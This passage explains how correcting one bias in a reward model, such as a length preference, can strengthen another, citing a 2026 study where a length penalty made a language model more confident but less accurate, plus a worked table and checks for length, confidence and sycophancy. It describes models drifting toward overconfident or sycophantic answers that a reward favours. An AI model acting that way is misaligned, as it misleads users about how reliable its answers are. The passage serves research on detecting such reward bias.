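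How much of a direction to remove also depends on the model. One test measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for confident wording and the correctness of the answer. Removing the full direction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing one and a half times as much reduced it to about zero in both. Measuring this required the correct answers.

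### How a correction can strengthen another bias

Removing one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a reward that penalised each token (a word or part of a word). As they raised the penalty, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

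Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, such as "I'm not sure, but", and that reward models already favour confident wording. This may not be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell much more than confidence rose. Shorter answers may also have left out reasoning that helped the model. The experiment used one language model and one reward model, with four training runs for each penalty.

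A simplified calculation shows how the correction could have this effect. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of extra length and one for each standard deviation of extra confidence. If both features follow bell curves in the language model's answers, training with a penalty strength of β = 1 moves each feature by its own weight plus the other feature's weight times the correlation between them. The table shows these shifts, in standard deviations, before and after the developer removes length from the reward.

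| Correlation between length and confidence in the language model's answers | Shift before the correction: length, confidence | Shift after the correction: length, confidence |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.5, +0.5 | −0.5, +1.0 |
| 0 | +1.0, +1.0 | 0, +1.0 |
| +0.5 | +1.5, +1.5 | +0.5, +1.0 |

In the first row, long answers tend to be hedged, so the preference for length had been limiting the shift towards confidence. Removing that preference doubles the shift, although the weight on confidence has not changed. In the second row, the correction affects only length, and in the third it also reduces the shift towards confidence. The reward model is the same in all three rows, so its scores on a fixed set of test responses would be the same too.

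Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test responses, and change only the language model that the reward is used to train. In one case the correction succeeds. In another it brings an improvement but also shifts another unwanted feature. In a third it replaces one bias with another, and in the fourth it overcorrects and makes the responses worse. No score calculated from the test responses can distinguish these cases, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

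They also found problems with published corrections. One method, which adjusts rewards for length, had reduced the average correlation between reward and length across all questions from 0.32 to 0.04. But choosing the best of several answers means comparing answers to the same question, and in those comparisons the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers on one benchmark and longer ones on another. When one of the models was used to choose the highest-scoring of many answers to mathematics problems, accuracy was 3.6 points lower after the correction. In a survey of 30 published works on reducing such biases, none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without shifting another.

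Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer can distinguish the four outcomes by also examining responses from the language models trained with the original and corrected rewards. The developer has to measure how the true quality of the responses changed and how much each unwanted feature changed. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. In 14,375 responses from eight models to posts about personal conflicts, those that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty could favour them. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

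This check covers only the features on the developer's list. Fein and colleagues found the preferences for answer position and writing style in reward models that were among the best available, and a developer tracking only length, confidence and sycophancy would have missed both. The check also requires a measure of true quality. For open-ended answers, that usually means gold items labelled by experts, who would also misjudge the corrected responses if they shared the raters' bias.
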